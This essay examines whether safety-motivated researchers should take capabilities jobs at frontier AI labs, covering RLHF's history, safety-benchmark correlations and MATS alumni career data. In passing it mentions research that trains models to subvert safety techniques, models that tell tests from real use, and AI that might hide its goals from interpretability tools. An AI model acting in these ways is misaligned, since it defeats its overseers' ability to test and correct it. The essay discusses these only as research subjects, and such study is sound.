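# Safety-Motivated Researchers in Capabilities Jobs at AI Labs: Their Reasons, Their Conflicts and How Openly the Roles Are Reported

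## Who are these researchers, and what is capabilities work?

Some of the people who build advanced AI believe it could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some do research meant to keep AI under control, while others make the models more capable. Jacob Coxon did the second kind of work, which Mathrubhumi described as three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the race to superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger.

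Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives two grounds for this kind of fear. The first is that nobody yet knows how to train a very powerful system to behave well reliably, and a system that outclassed human experts while pursuing goals in conflict with human interests could do enormous damage. The second is that fast progress could upset employment and the balance of power between nations, and competition could push companies or governments to deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Plenty of people in the industry disagree. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, describes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a prominent sceptic of AI safety.

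A safety-motivated person is someone whose main stated reason for working in AI is to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Safety work is research or engineering whose main aim is to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it) and safeguards such as filters against misuse. A safety-motivated employee can do capabilities work, because the first term describes a person and the second describes a task.

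### How labs build a frontier model, and who does which part

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers give it examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the connections slightly when it makes a mistake. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network has picked up patterns and abilities that nobody programmed into it.

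*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in stages. Developers and data workers first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model then learns to predict vast amounts of data. This takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

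The examples that follow come from Anthropic's job adverts, which describe roles in unusually concrete terms; other labs divide and name their teams differently. The duties in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* include comparing how efficiently different variants of the Transformer, the network design behind most leading models, use computing power. This is clearly capabilities work, because a more efficient variant produces a stronger model for the same money. Yet Anthropic recruits for the role partly by appealing to safety. The advert seeks applicants with "ambitious goals for AI safety and general progress", and its sample projects include a tool for visualising what goes on inside a model.

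Capabilities work also includes running and improving the infrastructure used to train models. An infrastructure engineer can speed up the training of every model at a lab without contributing a research idea. Anthropic wants its *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* to join the team that trains its production models, shorten each training step, trace faults in hardware and networks, and answer calls on evenings and weekends during a launch. It calls the work "highly operational".

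A base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the later stages of training, turns it into a useful assistant or an agent, a system that carries out tasks with limited supervision. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, which uses a score to reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects what people rate highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it reflects whether the answer is correct, which suits mathematics and code because a program can check the result. Developers alternate between these techniques and testing until the model meets their specification.

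An engineer hired through Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* builds the environments in which Claude, the company's model, learns to use a computer, write software by itself and reason through mathematics. Anthropic says the purpose is to "advance the capabilities and safety of large language models" and mentions working closely with its alignment staff. The sample projects are mostly about performance, though, and the reinforcement learning teams take credit for gains in the autonomy and coding ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

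Whether post-training is less worrying work than pretraining depends partly on when the work is done. In a substantial update to its advice in August 2024, 80,000 Hours reported an impression that building ever larger models did the most to bring powerful AI closer, and that post-training contributed less. Bengio and colleagues later found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. Someone who chose reinforcement learning in 2024 because it seemed less worrying would have a weaker case for that choice now.

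Some post-training jobs are described as alignment work. People cannot rate every output that a model produces during training, so engineers train a second network, a reward model, to predict those ratings and score the outputs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training* role involves building and scaling the systems that do this. The company presents the work as a way to align its AI systems with human values and make Claude "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Customers also pay for helpfulness, so this safety work improves the product, and the long dispute over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was ever really safety research applies to it too.

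Before release, staff test what the model can do and how it might misbehave. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the full extent of their abilities, its Interpretability team studies their inner workings, and its Alignment team studies their risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

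The job in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is close to this stage because the team writes assessments of a new model's most concerning tendencies before release. Much of its research, though, concerns systems more powerful than current ones. In one sample project, the researcher trains a model to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and measures how well it succeeds. The team also creates "model organisms of misalignment", models with deliberately induced faults, to learn how such faults arise. This safety research has little commercial use, since few customers would buy a deliberately faulty model. However, the team also develops defences against people who try to trick a model into breaking its rules, and this work helps protect a product.

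In the final stage, developers combine the model with a chat interface, filters, web access and other software, release the result, and keep adjusting it based on how people use it. In Anthropic's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator*, a product-side job, the engineer designs reinforcement learning environments that train Claude for office work. Sales staff then find customers. Selling is neither research nor engineering, so it falls outside the definition of capabilities work, but it raises the same worry about speeding up AI. 80,000 Hours groups sales, marketing, fundraising and operations with the engineering of stronger models, as jobs whose main effect is to make the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. Good products attract investment, which pays for the next round of training.

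### Effect, aim or team name

Few people would dispute that pretraining jobs are capabilities work. Anthropic classes research that makes language models more efficient as "capabilities", and wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish such work, to avoid speeding up progress elsewhere. Most people would also agree that research on model organisms of misalignment is safety work, although critics may doubt that it helps. People disagree about the jobs in between, such as reinforcement learning engineer, reward model builder and product engineer, because they judge these jobs by different criteria.

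80,000 Hours judges work mainly by its effect. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work where "a primary effect" is to speed up progress towards AI that could transform the world, as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely. It allows exceptions for work that reduces risk by more than it adds. Effect seems the right test for anyone who cares about catastrophe, but it is very hard to foresee. In *Defining alignment research*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) points out that great research tends to connect subfields in ways that become apparent only along the way, as when Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that cover all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they will regard as useless or harmful. Ngo adds that much of the industry's work improves performance in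 one narrow domain without carrying over to others. He thinks people concerned about general AI should count this "applications research" as neither alignment nor capabilities. Some product engineering fits that category, but it is doubtful that training a model for office work in general does.

People can know the aim of their own work more easily than its effect. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a definition that counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They find the definition simple and appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. Applying it to jobs takes some care, because a project and the person working on it can have different aims. An engineer may join a pretraining team in the hope of making the lab more cautious,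 but the purpose of the training run is still to produce a stronger model. If personal motive determined what counts as safety work, every safety-motivated employee, including sales staff, would be doing it.

Anthropic also sorts its research by aim, but uses three categories: "capabilities", "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Alignment capabilities research develops new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, while alignment science tests whether systems are really aligned. The company acknowledges that the new training methods are often economically valuable, so an outsider cannot tell from a lab's count of people "working on alignment" how many of them are also improving the product.

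Outsiders mostly have to rely on job titles and team names, which can mislead even specialists. According to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay opposed to working at the labs, 80,000 Hours once took down a listing for a software engineer on a "Human Data" team after a complaint. The stated reason was that the role might be more focused on capabilities than the original posting had suggested. Data from human raters can make a model safer, more capable or both, so the team's name alone doesn't show the purpose of its work.

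Capabilities work is defined here by its main effect and safety work by its main aim, so the same job can count as both. For example, building reward models is both if the engineer's project aims to prevent harm and its main result is a more capable assistant. Research that serves both ends is called dual-use research, whatever its author intended. Allowing this overlap seems better than assigning each job to a single category, which would hide the cases that people argue about.

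TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who ask whether some research is "really" alignment often want to know whether the researcher is a good person for doing it. TW123 proposes dropping the label and asking whether the research has a real chance of reducing the risk to human survival, and whether the market, governments and professional prestige already provide enough incentive to do it. Pretraining would almost certainly fail the second test, because labs already pay heavily for it. Model organisms of misalignment would be more likely to pass, and the reward-model job would remain a matter of judgement.

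### The AI safety community

Most of the people who care about these labels belong to a small, loose network that calls itself the AI safety community. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are one analyst's tally of organisations and their staff, so they depend on whom the analyst included. The researchers work inside the labs, at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and at universities. Training programmes, including the large MATS programme, prepare newcomers for research careers. Funders such as Coefficient Giving pay for much of the activity, career advisers such as 80,000 Hours steer people towards particular jobs, and members argue about all of it on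 web forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The community's ties are close. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder and that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

All of these groups have practical reasons to know who does what. A funder that pays to train safety researchers needs to know whether they go on to do safety research. An adviser who recommends a job needs to know what the work involves, and a graduate weighing an offer relies on that advice. The information also matters to people outside the community. In an abstract for a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Shazeda Ahmed describes a community whose members have spread through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, and whose claims are gaining influence over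 public debate about AI. A legislator who hears a warning or a reassurance from one of those members has reason to ask what work that person does.

Are safety-motivated people justified in taking capabilities jobs, given what they believe about the danger? And do the labs, training programmes, advisers and employees themselves openly report who is doing which work?

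## Can safety research be separated from capabilities work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that made AI more capable. Researchers worried about misaligned AI developed it from 2017 onwards, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. If their work did more to speed up AI than to make it safe, someone who takes a safety job at a frontier lab may still end up doing capabilities work.

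### How RLHF works

RLHF is useful for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. For example, it is unclear what formula would reward a simulated robot for doing a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. They showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot moving and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict the person's choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the robot to move in ways the model scored highly. The person also compared new clips as training went on, so the reward model and the robot improved together.

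The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. The robot can then practise for far longer than anyone would watch. In these experiments people judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the backflip took about an hour of their time.

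The researchers came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and both companies presented the method as safety research. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) argues that a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour, so it is safer if humans don't have to write goals by hand. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes the results as the first from a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety.

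Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble eventually. He explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that people struggle to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions, and that a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to had little interest in these deeper problems because they thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on solutions.

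### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Five years later OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 directly on them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

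The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of a network's connections) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. The final round of reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

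Some of the improvement was in safety. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. But it usually followed harmful instructions too, and when the prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size.

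It is hard to deny that using RLHF on GPT-3 was also capabilities work. Customers could get far more out of the model, even though its scores on some standard tests fell and the researchers had to mix pretraining data back in to recover most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size, and concluded that investing in alignment was more cost-effective for OpenAI's customers than training larger models. They saw this as good news for safety, because companies might refuse to adopt an alignment technique that made their models worse. But a technique that companies are eager to adopt is also likely to help them sell AI.

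OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, adapted to conversation. Its trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. The company credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### Did safety researchers speed up the field?

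Christiano defended his work on RLHF soon after ChatGPT came out, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the defence in the comments. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that people had not realised how good language models had become. ChatGPT was easy to access and built for conversation, and he thought training it on good examples of dialogue, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

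The evidence on this is mixed. Habryka called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, but that overstates its role, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on the newer GPT-3.5 series. A fairer comparison is between two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other with a reward model. Christiano had seen tests that suggested a real but modest difference between them, although other commenters noted that the training data might have differed too. Habryka then pointed to "Sydney", Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the training badly.

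More direct evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues, whose contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a version trained only on written examples. This is a clear advantage for RLHF, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained only on written examples would have failed as a product.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about replaceability, or whether someone else would have done the work anyway. Christiano was sure that RLHF would have come sooner or later. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. This did not reassure Habryka, because he regarded Schulman as safety-motivated too. The only other capabilities-focused lab that he knew had set up RLHF was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Ryan Kidd, who codirects the MATS training programme, agreed with Christiano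 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around the turn of 2026. Kidd said that the idea was already "in the water" and that someone else would have developed it before long.

Replaceability is an awkward defence because it reduces the benefits of the work along with the harms. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if others would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's contribution was neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a great deal, since it lets safety researchers move on to harder problems. But the head start was worth less than he had hoped, because follow-up methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected to show interesting results. He acknowledged that safety researchers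 could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

Christiano and Habryka both tried to estimate the harm. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought this probably placed him among the hundred people who had done the most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

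None of these numbers was measured, and they leave out effects that could matter more. Habryka worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race and that regulation would be harder to pass with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI. Christiano thought that holding RLHF back could have backfired, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would then have come more abruptly.

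Christiano conceded that it could be argued that safety-motivated people had done harm, mainly by helping to train language models at all. He considered RLHF a lesser matter.

### How much do safety and capabilities overlap?

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". People often compare capabilities research to improving a plane's engine and safety research to improving its steering. Kidd argued that better steering makes people willing to board, and then they want a faster engine. The only exception he could imagine was a secret lab with enormous resources and a perfectly loyal staff. He was "50-50" on whether RLHF had added to capabilities unnecessarily.

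In this loose sense he is probably right, since anything that makes people trust AI makes them want more of it. But this doesn't help someone choose between two safety jobs, because one of them may add far more to capabilities than the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the difference in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

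They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capabilities score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ran the same models on a range of safety benchmarks and checked how closely the safety rankings matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on safety as on capabilities, and −100% means that the order is reversed.

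| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
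| Resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | GCG | −28.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated strongly with general capability. MT-Bench matters most for the dispute about RLHF, because it measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, and RLHF trains models to satisfy those preferences. It correlated more strongly with the capabilities score than the general ability tests did with one another on average (67.5%). But more capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

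How researchers measure a property can matter as much as which property they choose. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives an answer with 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. Another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it combines calibration error with a second quantity that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A lab using the Brier score could therefore report better "calibration" just by training a more accurate model.

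These correlations are limited evidence about jobs because they come from comparing finished models, and so don't show what any particular research project added to capabilities. Someone who studies whether people can supervise a stronger AI system needs difficult questions to test it on, and stronger models naturally answer those questions better. The researchers reply that careful uses of a benchmark tend to give way to careless ones. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a safety result on bias questions that the benchmark included only as a comparison. The study also leaves out interpretability and the detection of hidden backdoors, which lacked established benchmarks. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

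In these results, some safety goals are clearly distinct from general capability, but researchers can't reliably identify them by argument alone. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also say that research gets mislabeled as safety work because people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from safety funders.

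### Having AI systems do the research

The overlap could grow if labs hand alignment research over to AI systems. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, coined the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. Kidd considers handing this research over to AI the safety community's main strategy, judging by money and staff. The strategy appeals mainly because many copies of an AI system working in parallel might do research in far less time than the decades people would need.

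Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Kidd that this sounded uncomfortably close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Alignment research and capabilities research both require an AI system to write training code, design and run experiments, and decide what to try next. A lab that builds an automated alignment researcher has therefore also built most of an automated capabilities researcher, and can switch it between the two tasks by changing its instructions.

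Capabilities research may also be easier to automate. A lab can usually tell whether a new training method has produced a stronger model, because the model gets higher scores. It is much harder to tell whether an alignment method has worked, especially on a system that might hide its goals. So the plan could speed up capabilities more than alignment, even at a lab that intends the opposite. Research on supervising such systems can also speed up capabilities. Ren and colleagues set out the argument that it is really late-stage capabilities work, since developers will need better-than-human feedback to train better-than-human systems.

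Some critics think the plan can't work, because any AI system strong enough to help would already be dangerous. Kidd answered that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had disproved this for software engineering. He accepted that critics could still doubt whether AI had "research taste" (good judgement about which ideas to pursue), which alignment might require. He had become more confident that labs could get useful work from AI systems before seeing obvious signs of danger. But he still feared that a system could acquire its own goals and hide them from interpretability tools too weak to find them.

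If the plan is sound, it provides a justification for many capabilities jobs. An engineer who makes Claude better at running experiments could fairly claim to be building a future alignment researcher. But the engineer would also be improving a product that Anthropic wants to sell anyway, so the justification depends on the lab's commitment to use the extra research capacity for safety.

### Should labs stop trying to separate them?

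Some people draw the opposite lesson from this overlap and argue that labs shouldn't have separate safety teams. They think promising alignment research is often inseparable from capabilities research. They want every team to count as a safety team, and managers to judge each team's results mainly by whether they increase confidence that advanced AI will go well.

This argument has some merit. Ouyang and colleagues valued working on real products because it showed them which alignment techniques worked and forced them to keep pace with progress in machine learning. Kidd believes that research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, could not have developed as well without highly capable models. Staff who work apart from the main training effort may also learn about a dangerous design too late to change it.

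Safety researchers may need capable models, however, without having to build them. Kidd pointed out that plenty of excellent interpretability research uses models some way behind the frontier, although he thought studying how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones would require newer models. Dropping the distinction between safety and capabilities work would also make it easier for a lab to count ordinary product improvements as safety work. Sycophancy and knowledge of weapons increased as models became more capable, so somebody has to work on such problems specifically.

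The distinction is also easier to apply than Kidd's remark suggests. Someone who studies the inner workings of a model may stumble on an idea for training models more efficiently. Most such ideas fail, and the valuable part is finding out which ones work. That requires experiments on training efficiency, and once the researcher starts running them, it should be obvious that the project has turned into capabilities work. However, this test would not have identified RLHF as capabilities work, because the purpose from the start was to make the model do what people wanted.

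Another proposal is to leave techniques like RLHF to capabilities researchers, who need them for their products anyway, while safety researchers work on the problems those techniques don't solve. This would have been hard in 2017, when few people saw a commercial use for RLHF, but it is much easier now that the method is standard. A safety-motivated person who improves ordinary RLHF today has a weaker case than Christiano had that the work is neglected.

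Christiano doesn't treat all research on RLHF as alignment research. He thinks each project needs an argument that it addresses an important way AI could fail. That seems a better response to the overlap between safety and capabilities work than abandoning the distinction, and one can still ask how much safety a project provides for each day it speeds up AI.

### Can a lab reassign its safety staff?

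Even a researcher whose work is clearly separate from capabilities may not be able to keep doing it. Critics of the labs argue that managers can order safety staff to do research they never signed up for, and can fire anyone who refuses. One critic passed on a rumour that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini, the company's main model, for release. The critic had heard it through an intermediary from someone with contacts at DeepMind and could not confirm it, so it deserves very little weight.

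A little first-hand testimony supports the other side. In early 2023 a recently hired Anthropic employee wrote that avoiding work relevant to capabilities had been easy and that nobody had applied any pressure. The employee guessed that the same would be true at DeepMind but not at OpenAI. Only the part about Anthropic came from experience, and it covered a short period when the company was much smaller. A researcher hired for a particular safety project may also have more freedom than an engineer with general skills.

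The employee was replying to someone considering applying for a security job at Anthropic. The applicant feared being pressured to do capabilities work, and also doing "alignment research" that later turned out to be capabilities work. The history of RLHF makes the second fear at least as reasonable as the first. If an alignment team gets more staff and computing power for the results that most help the product, its work can shift toward capabilities without a manager moving anyone to another team.

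Labs can also move staff towards safety, as Anthropic did in 2026. An applicant for a safety job would therefore do well to ask who sets the team's priorities and how often managers have moved people off the team to help with a launch.

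## How many people trained for safety go into capabilities work?

Programmes that train people for safety research teach skills that frontier labs also want for capabilities work. One criticism listed in Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) is that such programmes may speed up AI by "encouraging talent that ends up furthering capabilities". Funders also have a stake in how many trainees take this path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports that the team that funds MATS and similar projects spent over $150 million in 2025.

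Estimates of the share of graduates who go into capabilities work range from 1.4% to about 11%. They cover different groups at different times, and the lowest is based on one person.

### The MATS survey

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, by utilistrutil (a forum username), Gil and colleagues (2024), reports a career survey of alumni of the first four MATS programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. The 72 people who responded, in early to mid 2024, were 46% of those who had completed the programmes. Asked about their current work, 49% (about 35 people) chose "Working/interning on AI alignment/control", 29% (about 21) said they were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% (one person) chose "Working/interning on AI capabilities". Most of the others were doing something else, such as a postdoc on an unrelated topic.

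MATS originally published a figure of 7% and listed five people in capabilities work, then corrected the figure to 1.4%. It removed two of the five because they had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24, and so were outside the group the report covered. Two of the remaining three first answered the survey in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS still listed all three in the text, and calculated that adding the two late respondents would raise the figure to three out of 74, or 4.1%.

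MATS argued that 4.1% would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late. This is fair, since counting late respondents only if they worked on capabilities would make the share too high. It would be better to count all the late respondents, but MATS didn't say how many there were.

Of the three people, one described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another as "Pretraining team at Anthropic". The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which doesn't sound like capabilities work if jobs are classified by their main effect. MATS didn't say which one of the three was included in the statistics, so either one or none of the 72 respondents worked in pretraining.

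### What the missing answers could change

One capabilities worker among 72 people is too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 72 had been a random sample from a much larger group, the result would be consistent with a true share of up to about 7.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

They weren't a random sample, though, because alumni decided for themselves whether to answer. If 72 people were 46% of the total, there were about 156 early alumni, and the statistics leave out about 84 of them. Let q be the fraction of those 84 who worked on capabilities. The share among all early alumni is then:

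$$\frac{1 + 84q}{156}$$

| Share of the missing 84 in capabilities work | Share of all 156 early alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 1.4% (the same as respondents) | 1.4% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 11.4% |
| 100% | 54.5% |

The first and last rows are only mathematical limits, and the first is already too low because the two late respondents were among the missing 84. With them included, at least three of the 156 people (1.9%) had put themselves in the capabilities category by September 2024.

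It is harder to say how far above 1.9% the true figure was. Someone who had joined a pretraining team might have been reluctant to tell a safety programme about it, or might have lost touch. According to an unsigned analysis of a later MATS survey, from 2025, the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. But those alumni could include people in capabilities work, since a well-paid job at Anthropic counts as success by most standards. People who had given up on AI altogether may have been the least likely to reply.

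Survey researchers sometimes use late respondents as a rough guide to people who never answer. Two late respondents chose the capabilities category, compared with one of the 72 people (1.4%) who answered on time. Two would be 20% of the late respondents if there were ten of them and 5% if there were forty. Both rates are well above 1.4%, which is some reason to think the published figure was too low, although two people are very little evidence.

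### Looking people up instead

Another way to deal with non-response is to look people up instead of surveying them. One independent researcher did this for 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, the governance programme GovAI and the journalism programme Tarbell. In reply to a reader's question, the researcher estimated that about 4.5% of them, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the explicit safety teams.

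This doesn't exactly measure how many people went into capabilities work, because the 30 could include someone on a lab's policy or legal staff and would exclude someone building more capable models at a smaller company. People still in a fellowship also lower the percentage, because they had not yet had the chance to take a job afterwards. The researcher worked quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to classify careers, and advised readers to treat the results as a rough indication.

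The 4.5% average across nine fellowships may hide large differences between them. Of the people in the database, 218 came from MATS and 192 from GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which mainly prepare people for policy work. Few of those 192 would be obvious candidates for a pretraining team. The researcher did not break down the 30 by fellowship. If half of them came from MATS, they would be about 7% of the MATS fellows in the database, and if all of them did, about 14%.

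### Eight safety roles for each capabilities role

The highest figure, one capabilities role for every eight safety roles, comes from the comments under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One commenter worried that training programmes were also feeding people into capabilities work. Another replied that the MATS survey, leaving out independent researchers, implied only about three people in capabilities for every 100 in safety. A third then gave the one-to-eight figure, citing MATS's "longitudinal" career data. This commenter referred to "our alumni", so presumably works at MATS, and thought the programme would do more good than harm even at a far worse ratio.

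A ratio of eight to one means that about 11% of people in either kind of role work on capabilities. The 1.4% isn't directly comparable, because it was a share of all respondents, including those in neither kind of role. The survey found about 56 people in safety work, counting independent researchers, and one in capabilities, so the comparable figure is 1.8%, still only about a sixth of 11%.

Newer figures from MATS don't include the share of alumni working on capabilities. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 446 fellows had gone through the programme, that 80% had found permanent jobs in AI safety, and that about 98% were employed in some capacity. He counted some independent researchers living on grants in the 80%. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it also said that about 80% of alumni were working "directly in AI safety/security".

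If the 80% of alumni in safety work and the ratio of eight safety roles to one capabilities role come from the same data and use the same definition of safety work, then 10% of alumni, or about 45 people, would be in capabilities work. About 8% would be employed in something else. These numbers are consistent with each other, but MATS has not confirmed that the two figures share the same data and definition.

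Non-response probably isn't the only reason the ratio is so much worse than the survey suggested. It could explain the whole gap only if about one in six of the missing early alumni worked on capabilities, which seems high because it is roughly twelve times the rate among respondents. The newer figure comes from "longitudinal" data, which follow people over time, and it may include fellows from later programmes and early alumni who have since changed jobs. The method probably differed too. In 2024 MATS told a reader that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Someone who classifies a job from the outside may call it capabilities work when the person doing it would call it alignment.

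For MATS alumni today, the eight-to-one ratio is probably a better guide than the 1.4% figure. If the ratio comes from that tracking, it doesn't depend on who chose to answer, and MATS has little reason to exaggerate how many of its alumni work on capabilities. But the commenter gave no totals, date or definition of a capabilities role, so an outsider can't check it. An estimate of about 10% would be reasonable for MATS, though the true share could be considerably higher or lower. It would be unwise to apply this estimate to programmes that train people for governance or journalism.

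### Self-description and mixed roles

A single number is hard to produce because some jobs mix safety and capabilities. A survey could count the "alignment and pretraining" job at Anthropic as safety, capabilities, both, or half of each. When a reader asked how MATS had handled safety jobs at the labs, it replied that people on safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control" and that some had also chosen "capabilities". Letting people choose both is a sensible way to describe mixed jobs, but it means each respondent decides how to classify their own.

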